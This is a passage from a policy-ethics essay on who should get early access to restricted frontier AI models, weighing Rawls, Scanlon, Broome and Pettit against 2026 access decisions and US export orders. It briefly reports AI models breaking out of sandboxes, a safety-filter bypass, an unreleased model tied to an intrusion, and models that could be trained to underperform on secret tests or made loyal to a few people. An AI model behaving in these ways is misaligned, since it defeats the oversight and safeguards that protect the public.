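Meanwhile Anthropic could use its strongest models for its own biology research. In June it reported that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. It has also built a laboratory for physical experiments and bought a biotech start-up for about $400 million in stock, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. The company says that it wants to work on diseases that drug companies neglect for financial reasons, and that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a company that develops drugs has a commercial interest in who else gets its best drug-design model, which makes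 outside checks on its safety claims more important. In September Anthropic said it had found cases in which its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons, and some people were sceptical.

OpenAI's three conditions for GPT-Rosalind all concern the applicant. Meeting them makes misuse by that applicant less likely, but it doesn't make the public better prepared for when someone publishes a comparable model without conditions. If the restriction is also meant to gain time, somebody has to decide what to do with it, such as getting every DNA-synthesis company to screen its orders, and check whether it is being done.

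## Whether unequal access is fair to those left out

Groups left without access to an AI model could all call their treatment unfair, but they would mean different things by it. Eligible scientists outside the United States had to wait almost five months longer than Americans for GPT-Rosalind. In April, most hospitals had no access to Mythos Preview, while large technology companies were using it to repair their own products. The US order of 12 June barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company pointed out.

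The scientists missed a benefit that their American colleagues enjoyed. Earlier access next time, or a share in the results, would make up for much of that. The hospitals remained exposed while others gained protection, but they can be protected without using the model if somebody else finds and repairs the flaws in their systems. Neither kind of help would resolve the foreign employees' complaint, which was that the government had treated them as a security risk because of their nationality. To resolve it, the government would have to judge people individually, on evidence about them, and give its reasons.

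One organisation can have all three complaints. An Indian bank without access in June was falling behind American banks that had the model, couldn't use it to check its own software, and was run by people whom the US government had just barred as a group. A discount on a later product would help the bank compete but wouldn't address the other two complaints.

### The case for a short list

Supporters of a restricted release can defend it to the people it leaves out by arguing that it lowers the risk for everyone, including them. They can add that no equal arrangement does as well, because giving the model to everybody would arm attackers and giving it to nobody would leave dangerous flaws in place, and that the inequality ends when the reason for it ends. If all this is true, meeting an excluded hospital's demand for equality would put its own patients at greater risk.

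A restricted release makes a hospital safer if it runs up-to-date software from Glasswing partners. It may not help a hospital whose old machines can't be updated with the repairs, and attackers can study the published repairs to find flaws those machines still have. That hospital is probably safer than if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public in April, but it may be less safe than if nobody had had the model.

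Equal treatment would plausibly have been worse in the first few weeks. That is a reason to have a list, but it doesn't settle whether the list should consist of large American firms. A developer could also admit no outsiders and offer to scan anyone's code on the same terms. Anthropic now does something close to this for business customers outside its vetting programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It had no such service for Mythos in April, and a paid service still leaves out organisations that can't afford it.

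Nobody can check in advance that the inequality will end. Anthropic set a condition for wider access, which was robust safeguards, but no date.

### Rawls, Scanlon and Broome

The philosopher John Rawls held that economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that under this difference principle, the worst off must do better than under any other feasible arrangement, so gaining something from an inequality isn't enough. The table applies the principle to an invented case and gives the chance of a serious breach within a year.

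| Arrangement | Large software firm | Small hospital |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone gets the model | 20% | 40% |
| Nobody gets it | 15% | 30% |
| Selected firms get it | 5% | 27% |
| Selected firms get it and must help hospitals | 12% | 22% |

Giving the model to selected firms makes both organisations safer than either equal arrangement does, as its supporters argue. It also has the lowest total risk, 32 percentage points against 34 for the last row. Under Rawls's principle, the last row would still be preferable because the hospital is safest there. The firm is less safe in that row because its engineers spend part of their time on other people's systems.

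Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic economic institutions, and he defined the least advantaged by income. A company's list of test partners is a much smaller matter, and many of the people it leaves out live in other countries. The principle is therefore only an analogy here, but it is still a reason to doubt that a scheme is fair just because some of its benefits indirectly reach hospitals.

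Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that Scanlon lets people object only on their own behalf and compares their objections one by one. Many small losses therefore can't together outweigh one person's grave loss. A thousand companies that each lost a few sales to a Glasswing partner couldn't reasonably reject a restriction that saved a patient's life. Patients at an excluded hospital have a much stronger objection than those companies, but so would patients at another hospital if an amateur attacked it after a public release.

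People can also object to the way a principle treats them. If one rule distributes a burden by race and another distributes it at random, only the racial rule is disrespectful. A foreign hospital might be excluded either by a ban on foreigners or by a rule that admits only organisations able to keep the model secure. The hospital could reasonably reject the ban, because nationality is poor evidence of how well it guards its passwords. It would find the security rule harder to reject, and it could take steps to meet it.

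In an example of Scanlon's, city officials have to remove hazardous waste, and some of it will escape into the air. They may go ahead if they take precautions and warn residents to stay indoors. This suggests that a developer that gives only a few defenders access owes everyone else a warning about what attacks to expect and when comparable models are likely to spread. But a warning would help a hospital much less than it helps those residents, because a hospital can't go offline for six months.

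The hospital with old machines resembles another case in the encyclopedia, in which debris from a passing aircraft kills a farmer who never flies. He bore the risk of air travel and got none of the benefits. Contractualists can reply that he still benefited from living in a society where people may pursue their own aims, even at a small risk to others. The hospital similarly benefits from the general practice of publishing repairs, which protects its newer computers.

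The philosopher John Broome separates what is fair from what should be done overall. In his theory, as Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, a person's claim to a good is a reason to give it to them because it is owed to them. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims must get equal treatment. A developer with two equal claimants and one early-access place could be perfectly fair to both by admitting neither. That would usually be a waste, and the benefit of admitting one can outweigh the unfairness to the other.

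Broome's theory fits unequal access better than the other two because, under it, an excluded hospital can have a valid complaint even if the decision was right. The developer then has a reason to make up for the unfairness, for instance by putting the hospital first in the next round. Piller adds that competitors might rather nobody got a good than see a rival win it. A bank that lost business to a Glasswing partner might feel this way, but a hospital whose software a partner had repaired would have little reason to.

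### Ten places and forty applicants

Developers limit how many organisations get early access partly to prevent misuse. According to Techlusive's *India seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI, but US hesitates to share* (2026), there were also questions in Washington about whether admitting more organisations would leave less computing power for the government. Excluding a hospital because it might leak the model protects other people, but excluding it to save computing power for a federal agency is rationing, and the agency's need should then be weighed against the hospital's.

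Suppose a developer has ten places and forty applicants, all able to keep the model secure. Ten of the applicants are large cloud providers, ten are unpaid maintainers of open-source software, and twenty are hospital networks in small countries. The table gives invented figures for each kind of applicant. The last column is the number of people who depend on the applicant, multiplied by how much access raises the applicant's chance of fixing serious flaws in time.

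| Applicant | People who depend on it | Chance of fixing flaws without access | Chance with access | People protected per place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloud provider | 50 million | 80% | 90% | 5 million |
| Maintainer | 30 million | 20% | 40% | 6 million |
| Hospital network | 2 million | 10% | 15% | 0.1 million |

The cloud provider already has a large security team, so access improves its chances only a little. The hospital network gains even less because it has hardly anyone to act on what the model finds. The next table compares ways of filling the ten places, in which someone who relies on two protected services counts twice.

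| Method | Who gets the places | People protected |
|---|---|---:|
| Most people dependent | 10 cloud providers | 50 million |
| Most people protected | 10 maintainers | 60 million |
| Greatest need | 10 hospital networks | 1 million |
| Equal lottery | On average 2.5 cloud providers, 2.5 maintainers, 5 hospital networks | 28 million |
| Lottery weighted by need | On average 1.1 cloud providers, 2.2 maintainers, 6.7 hospital networks | 20 million |

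Picking the largest organisations protects fewer people than picking the ones that would gain most from access. Picking by need does very badly here, mainly because the hospitals lack staff. If the developer also sent engineers who raised a hospital network's chance of fixing its flaws to 50 per cent, giving that network a place would protect 800,000 people. Giving the place to a maintainer would still protect 7.5 times as many. The hospital should then come first only if protecting a patient matters more than 7.5 times as much as protecting a user of the maintainer's software, which is quite possible because an attack on a hospital can kill people. Without the engineers, protecting a patient would have to matter 60 times as much.

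Scanlon's method makes it harder to rely on totals like these, because it compares people's objections one by one. In a well-known example by John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left to drown, so the method seems to lead to a coin toss. Many contractualists want to save the five, and argue that a coin toss treats four of them as if they weren't there. The same argument would let a developer count the people each applicant protects, at least when those people face similar harm.

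In Broome's terms, the 50 million people who depend on the cloud provider don't strengthen its claim to a place. They give the developer a separate reason to admit it, and they may have their own claims to protection. The hospital network probably has the strongest claim of the three, because it needs help most. A lottery at least gives every applicant a chance, though Broome considers it second best because applicants with equal claims still get unequal results. The weighted lottery in the table gives a maintainer twice a cloud provider's chance and a hospital network three times, but it's hard to see how anyone could establish that those weights are right.

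A mixed rule avoids some of these problems. The developer could give seven places to maintainers and draw lots among the hospital networks for the other three, with engineers included. This would protect about 44 million people instead of 60 million and give each network a 15 per cent chance of a place. It would be easier to justify to the hospitals than a rule that gave them no chance.

Many countries gave health workers some of the first Covid-19 vaccines because they were more exposed than most people and everyone else needed them to stay well. A retired teacher could accept waiting behind a nurse who might soon be treating her, especially as more doses were on the way. Ee and Kraprayoon make a similar comparison for cyber defence. They suggest choosing defenders either by reach, which favours cloud and security companies with many customers, or by the consequences of an attack, which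 favours power and water suppliers.

The case for early access is stronger in one respect than the case for vaccinating nurses first, because a cloud provider's customers can be safe without ever using the model, while the teacher eventually needed her own dose. It's weaker in other respects, because those with early access could use the model to attack people still waiting for it or to gain a commercial lead over them, and nurses could do neither with a vaccine.

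### Failing to protect and doing harm

Most people think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to protect them, so a hospital refused access seems to have a weaker complaint against the developer than against whoever breaks into its systems, though its complaint may still be strong. Scanlon's Rescue Principle holds that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when one could do so by making a slight or moderate sacrifice. The cost of the OpenBSD search was a slight sacrifice for Anthropic, which was worth $965 billion in August according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. Searching the systems of every hospital in the world and paying people to repair them would not be a slight sacrifice, so the principle supports helping many more organisations without requiring the company to help all of them.

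Some ways of withholding a tool come closer to doing harm than others. The order of 12 June locked out foreign healthcare and utility companies that had been scanning their systems with Mythos, according to NewsX's *Why Anthropic's Mythos Became The Hottest Topic At G7*. Losing access left an organisation that had planned its security work around the model worse off than if it had made other plans from the start. The US government also stopped Anthropic from helping, which goes further than declining to help and is like holding back someone who is about to throw a rope to a drowning man.

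The reason for withholding can matter too. Scanlon discusses a drug that could save either one patient or five others. Many people think a doctor may give it to the five, but may not withhold it from the one so that he dies and his organs can save them. A government that kept a scarce tool for its own hospitals would be like the doctor who gives the drug to the five. If it withheld the tool to keep foreign networks open to its spies, it would be using their vulnerability, as a doctor who withheld the drug to get organs would be using the patient's death. Scanlon doubts that intentions directly settle what is permissible, but foreign hospitals would have good reason to reject a principle that allowed governments to withhold the tool for spying.

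Giving the model to an untrustworthy user is usually worse than leaving one honest applicant without it, because the developer would be supplying the means of an attack. Suppose admitting an applicant would prevent $1 million in losses if the applicant is honest and careful, but cause $50 million in losses if the applicant misuses or leaks the model. If the developer weighs both kinds of loss equally, it should admit any applicant whose chance of misusing or leaking the model is below about 2 per cent. If it gives double weight to harm it helps to cause, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. This is a good reason to vet applicants more carefully, but not to reject a whole nationality, since many of those people would be well below either threshold.

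### What excluded firms and countries complained of

The twelve launch partners of Glasswing were all American. In an interview, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked, "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). The usual reply is that users everywhere are safer when Microsoft or Apple repairs its software. This partly answers the complaint about exposure, but it applies less well to JPMorganChase, because a bank's repairs to its own systems mostly protect its own customers.

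The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that restricted schemes favour big, well-known firms, and that many of the same firms got early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. It argues that attackers can use open models that are nearly as good. It cites a test by the security start-up Aisle, which gave eight models the code containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected the flaw. Finding a flaw is much easier once someone has picked out the relevant code, so the test doesn't show that the models are as good as Mythos Preview. If they were, the excluded defenders could use them too, and would have lost much less than R Street suggests.

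Governments of middle powers complained mainly about exposure. Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported that India asked the US administration in April for "equitable" access for its companies, and that officials said they didn't want to favour some Indian firms over others. In Europe, Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil* reported that Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview, but Germany's cyber-security agency had only talked to Anthropic about it. The agency's head said that whether such tools would be on the open market had profound implications for national and European sovereignty.

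Anthropic responded mainly by admitting more organisations. The June expansion included a few undisclosed Indian ones, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Less than two weeks later, the American order cut them off along with everyone else. Leaders at the G7 summit then discussed access for "trusted partners", but South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the US government first eased the ban on 26 June for trusted American firms. India was still negotiating for access in mid-July. Its cyber-security agency was testing systems with other models that offered about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capability, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

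A columnist in Business Standard asked whether such restrictions serve security or trade, noting that governments have often used security as an excuse to protect their own industries. But the columnist also reported that China, which had been gaining influence through cheap models, was considering limits on exporting its best ones, and took this as a sign that the security concerns might be real. If China does impose such limits, countries that the United States leaves out will have fewer alternatives.

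Even an invitation may not help small organisations. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that hospitals and utilities have to keep their systems running all day and often can't install every patch. Running Mythos also cost roughly 25 times as much as running smaller models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate access for such organisations and to help develop cheaper tools, including some that recommend other protections when patching isn't possible.

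The model can replace some of the missing staff. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in 12 days, work that used to take a larger team months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). But Anthropic advises managers to set aside more staff to confirm the flaws the model finds and approve the repairs. A hospital with no security team can't follow that advice, so the best way to address its complaint is to send it staff or have a supplier do the work.

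### The nuclear treaty and the promise of equality later

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, also divided its members into those that were allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that were not. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, said the basic bargain was that states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and states that had them promised to give them up eventually (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2000).

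The first promise applied immediately, while the second had no deadline. In 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely without agreeing on a plan for disarmament. Foreign Policy In Focus lists the lack of such a plan among the factors behind India's bomb, along with China's nuclear test in 1964 and the arrival of an American aircraft carrier in the Bay of Bengal during the 1971 war. India, which had never joined the treaty, carried out five nuclear tests in May 1998.

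In the autumn after India's nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to the prime minister, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He wrote that the nuclear powers showed no signs of moving decisively towards a world free of atomic danger. He called the system discriminatory because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council kept their weapons while telling everyone else to disarm. He argued that India had always wanted either global disarmament or equal security for all.

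Critics doubted that this explained India's nuclear tests. An article in Himal Southasian argued that India's decision to test had nothing to do with such principles, and that India had long called nuclear deterrence abhorrent. Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* defends the treaty much as supporters defend restricted AI access. It argues that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa turned away from nuclear weapons voluntarily, and that states without these weapons make everyone safer by helping to stop their spread.

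That defence may be right, but people who think a restriction is unfair are less likely to support it. Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* argues that one can reject the charge of apartheid, which Indian officials had made since the late 1960s, and still recognise its political power. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that India's government began work on domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the American order of June 2026. Indians also debated a $5 billion annual AI fund and greater use of open models, according to Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026). If many excluded countries succeed in building advanced models, more developers could release a dangerous one by mistake.

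Unlike nuclear weapons, a given AI capability soon becomes cheap, so a restriction on any one model is likely to be temporary. But new models keep arriving, and Anthropic was on its fourth Mythos model by November. If selected organisations get each new model first, the inequality can still be permanent. A hospital could, for example, always be six months behind a large technology company.

The countries that Anthropic and the US government left out also had no equivalent of the treaty's bargain. A fair bargain might give them repairs while they wait and a condition for wider access that outsiders can check. In return, they could promise to protect the model and not to use its answers to train rival models. Instead, each government has had to negotiate for itself. India did this successfully in nuclear policy. In 2008 the US Congress approved a civil nuclear agreement with India, which still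 hadn't joined the treaty (Stimson Center, 2018). India can bargain over AI too, because it is a large market where Anthropic has opened an office, but a hospital network in a small country has much less to offer.

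## Who has the authority to decide

Suppose a developer gives its ten early-access places to the right ten organisations. An excluded hospital could agree with every choice and still object that the developer was accountable to nobody and could choose worse next month. Choosing better organisations wouldn't resolve this objection, which is about who holds the power to choose.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gave the objection its best-known modern form in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave's life goes well only while the master stays kind, so the slave has to watch the master's moods and keep his favour. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree even if the master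 leaves him alone.

Pettit accepts power when the people subject to it keep some control over it. A tax office takes people's money, but they can challenge its demands in court and vote to change the rates. In later work he proposed a "tough luck" test for public decisions, under which people who lose out should be able to put it down to bad luck and not to somebody's ill will. A hospital that lost a properly run lottery for early access could do that, but one that never heard back about its application couldn't tell whether its security was too weak or it just didn't know the right people.

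### A company as the kindly master

Aspen Digital noted that in spring 2026 developers alone decided who got early access to models with strong hacking skills. Most of Anthropic's first choices for Mythos Preview were easy to defend, but the organisations it left out had no way to hold it to good choices, which makes Anthropic a kindly master in Pettit's terms.

Refusing to sell something isn't usually domination. A baker who turns a customer away has little power over him if there is another bakery across the road. Similarly, a developer's power over defenders depends on whether they can get an adequate substitute. This power is greatest while only the developer has the capability, which is also when early access is most valuable.

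Somebody had to decide in April, and Anthropic knew the model better than anyone else. That is a good defence of an emergency decision, but a weaker defence of keeping the same arrangement for the fourth Mythos model seven months later, when there had been time to set up something better.

An episode in June shows why unseen power worries people even when it does little harm. Users were normally notified when Fable 5's filters passed a request to a weaker model. But at launch, according to the Stimson Center, users got no notice if the filters had flagged a request as suspected distillation. AI researchers accused Anthropic of misleading users and hampering open-source research. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after launch. Public criticism worked as a check only because people knew about the policy.

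### What a developer gains either way

A developer has money at stake whether it restricts a model or releases it. It can charge more when access is scarce. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Mythos 5, though this may be partly because AI models tend to get cheaper over time. Restriction can also make customers dependent on the developer. A power company that has built its security work around one restricted model can't easily switch to another, and it has a reason not to criticise a developer that might withdraw its access.

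A developer's choice of who gets early access can also affect competition among its customers. Four Comcast employees argue in an Aspen Digital paper that if one company gets access and its competitor doesn't, buyers may move to the one that looks safer. Comcast runs communications networks that could qualify for early access, so its employees have an interest in how developers choose. But they are right that an excluded company can't tell whether it was excluded because of risk, relevance or relationships.

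Releasing a model can instead win its developer market share while other people bear most of the harm. Commey writes a private developer's aim as π − χ*J*, where π is its profit, *J* is the total harm, discounted over time, and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears. The table applies this to two invented cases, one where release would mostly help attackers and one where it would mostly help defenders who can't get the capability any other way. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

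| | Profit if restricted | Harm if restricted | Profit if released | Harm if released |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release mostly helps attackers | 30 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Release mostly helps defenders | 60 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm makes the wrong decision in both cases. In the first it prefers release, which is worth 40 to it against 29 for restriction. In the second it prefers restriction, by 52 to 46. It would reverse the first decision if it bore more than 22 per cent of the harm, and the second if it bore more than 25 per cent. A developer's decision to restrict or release its model may therefore reflect profit rather than a commitment to safety or openness.

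Making developers pay for more of the harm they cause would raise χ. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that such liability would also delay public releases without changing how companies use their models internally, since internal use causes little direct harm that anyone could sue over.

### The government enters

The US government began taking part in these decisions on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told officials to design a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with it to select those partners. An earlier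 draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order expressly creates no mandatory licence for new models. It also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. The order lists rural hospitals among the organisations that officials should help to get security tools, but a hospital couldn't use it to challenge a refusal.

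Ten days later the government used a different power to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to shut both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had led to the order. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, described the bypass found by Amazon's researchers as grave. Sacks said the government acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's undersecretary for export controls, declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had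 raised concerns with the White House. He said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Officials used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to all foreigners. The export rules also cover the release of a technology, but someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's skills by distillation.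 But the same rules let companies show foreigners in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Three days later, the government sent a letter allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved defenders and infrastructure providers, but the letter didn't mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic announced at the same time that it would give officials earlier access to important new models, assign staff to help test them and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, and all of it may be sensible. But Anthropic had reason to please the government, as Pettit's slave has reason to please his master, and outsiders can't tell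 how much it would have offered without the shutdown.

### OpenAI's customers and a private framework

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked it to start with a small group of partners, and that it told officials which partners were taking part. Bloomberg put the number at 20, according to The Stack. OpenAI didn't name them publicly. It agreed to the arrangement as the fastest way to a wider release, but said the arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral).

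By July this had apparently become a wider policy. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Quartz (2026), also following CNBC, described Gold Eagle as the body that would choose the partners. The June order gives that clearinghouse only the job of coordinating work to find and fix software flaws, and a separate provision has developers and officials choose partners together. So the published documents don't confirm CNBC's account, though officials may have done more than the order describes.

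Both sides could be right about whether it was voluntary. The June order bars officials from using its section on AI models to create a compulsory licence, but leaves their other legal powers untouched, including the export controls they had just used. A developer was free to refuse but knew that the government had recently shut down a competitor's models within hours. Pettit's theory describes this kind of situation, in which someone who can interfere at will may never need to.

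Officials finished the framework for reviewing models at the beginning of August and decided not to publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested changes in late July, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risks". It was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one.

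In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. They argued that secrecy helps the largest developers, which have seen the rules, while smaller and open-source companies have to guess what they are (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

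Officials and developers have since added a nonbinding accord on safety. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic set deadlines for it. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and a committee of its board is to review compliance by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of the announced deadlines concerns how early users are chosen.

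### Whether the government has a better claim

A government has a better claim than a company to make decisions that affect everyone's safety. Voters can remove it, courts can overrule it, and it doesn't need to earn a profit from the model. It can also weigh harms that a company has no reason to consider. These advantages weaken when the government keeps its rules secret, since voters can't judge a policy they haven't seen and a court may not hear a case until after the harm has occurred. Legion Legaltech sued eleven days after the shutdown, and the government lifted the order a week later.

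A government's refusal is also harder to get around than a company's. A hospital that Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI, but officials can keep both companies' models from it. Officials have conflicts of interest too. The NSA, which decides which models to cover, collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it may benefit from flaws that other countries haven't repaired.

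There were also grounds to suspect favouritism. The government had tried earlier in the year to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that Anthropic wasn't the only target. But Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received only a request, and without published standards outsiders couldn't tell whether the difference was justified.

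Having companies and officials jointly decide who gets access can make matters worse for those they refuse. A rejected hospital may not know whether the developer left it off the list or an official removed it, and each can blame the other.

The government also lacks power over the substitutes that are easiest to get. The framework covers only closed American models, so it did not apply to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published a few weeks after the framework was finished. An American developer could likewise avoid review by publishing its model's weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

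### A wide gap between internal and public models

A developer that restricts a model gains power both by choosing the early users and by keeping the model for its own use. AI Futures Notes argues that a long delay before public release could lead to an extreme concentration of power. If models eventually do most of the research on their successors, whoever directs that work could make later models loyal to a few people. Everyone else would see only older models and so would have little reason to object in time. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the same group, a few company leaders and senior officials watch such a process while the public is months behind.

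A delay in release doesn't slow the developer's own work. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a commentator who expects the gap between insiders and the public to widen steadily under government review. Zvi thinks the public will stay a fixed amount of time behind. Who is right depends on how fast models improve. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 5.7 months. At that rate, a 30-day delay lets insiders use models that can handle tasks about 13 per cent longer than the public's models can, and this lead stays the same from one model to the next. If AI-assisted research cut the doubling time to two months, the same delay would give insiders a lead of about 41 per cent.

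Actual delays have been longer. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, according to AI Futures Notes, and the public got its first model of that class, with filters, 105 days later. By Lyptus Research's estimate, a delay that long gives a lead of about 50 per cent. The estimate is a rough guide because it is based on a hacking test, which doesn't measure how well a model does research or how much power it gives its owner.

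The argument is stronger for future models than for those of 2026, because an advantage in finding software flaws falls far short of control of a country. Public release also narrows the gap less than it seems. Fable 5 let everyone see how well the new model could write programs, but Anthropic and its partners kept access to the hacking skills that the filters blocked.

According to Axios, the government's framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. This would partly address the worry about developers, because they couldn't freely use a model while the public waited for it. But during that month, government reviewers would have some of the best access to it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their release, so a developer could already have used one for months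 before the review began.

### Do outside testers and partners close the gap?

Developers can reply that outsiders do see their strongest models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, Britain's AI Security Institute tested it, and partners such as Mozilla published what they found. After that, Anthropic couldn't easily have hidden the model's abilities.

Knowing about a capability gives outsiders little control over it. On 12 June, every Glasswing partner that had moved to Mythos 5 lost access to the model within hours, regardless of the partner's location or conduct. Partners that can lose access so easily may also hesitate to criticise the people who provide it.

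Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that an outsider can sometimes trigger a very strong check. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and reportedly had influence with the White House. A university researcher with the same evidence might only have been able to file a bug report.

Testers also usually arrive too late to reduce the gap. They often examine a model shortly before its release, when the developer may have already used it for months. This delay can be dangerous. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI itself didn't notice the intrusion for a week. Testers would be a better check if they could examine models when internal use begins, publish their findings without the developer's permission, and take serious concerns to someone with the power to act. AI Futures Notes goes further, proposing that companies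 release a model that can nearly automate AI research before using it for their own research. That would close the gap, but if the model were also good at hacking, defenders would lose their head start.

### Making the choice answerable

Anthropic responded to the June order by asking for a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. An organisation that applies for access to Anthropic's restricted models could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same things. The table lists six remedies and the complaint each one addresses.

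| Remedy | Complaint it addresses | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants can't tell whether the list rewards need or connections | Criteria can be public and still be bad |
| Reasons for refusal | A refused applicant doesn't know what to improve | The same people keep the final say |
| Appeal | Nobody can correct a mistake | An appeal uses up some of the head start |
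| Expiry date | A temporary restriction can quietly become permanent | Officials or developers can keep renewing it |
| Independent review | The decision-maker judges its own case | Reviewers may depend on those they review |
| Seats for other countries | People abroad bear the effects but have no vote | More members mean more delay and more leaks |

Secrecy is easier to justify for the government's hacking tests than for its rules for choosing partners. If officials published the tests, developers could train models to do badly on them and attackers would learn which skills the government feared most. But telling a hospital that it needs hardware security keys and two people to check the findings gives attackers nothing useful. Aspen Digital compares this to the disclosure of software flaws, where researchers publish their deadlines and procedures from the start. It wants public rules on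 who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order access widens, who coordinates the process and what happens to those who misuse their access.

A brief reason, such as "Your suppliers could reach the model through an unprotected account", would show the applicant what to fix without revealing secrets. A published reason would also have helped in June, when the Commerce Department's export office treated Fable 5 as too dangerous for any foreigner. According to Anthropic, the department's testing centre, CAISI, later agreed that even the model's original filters were very strong. There may be a good explanation for the difference, such as evidence that Anthropic never saw, but the public has no way to judge.

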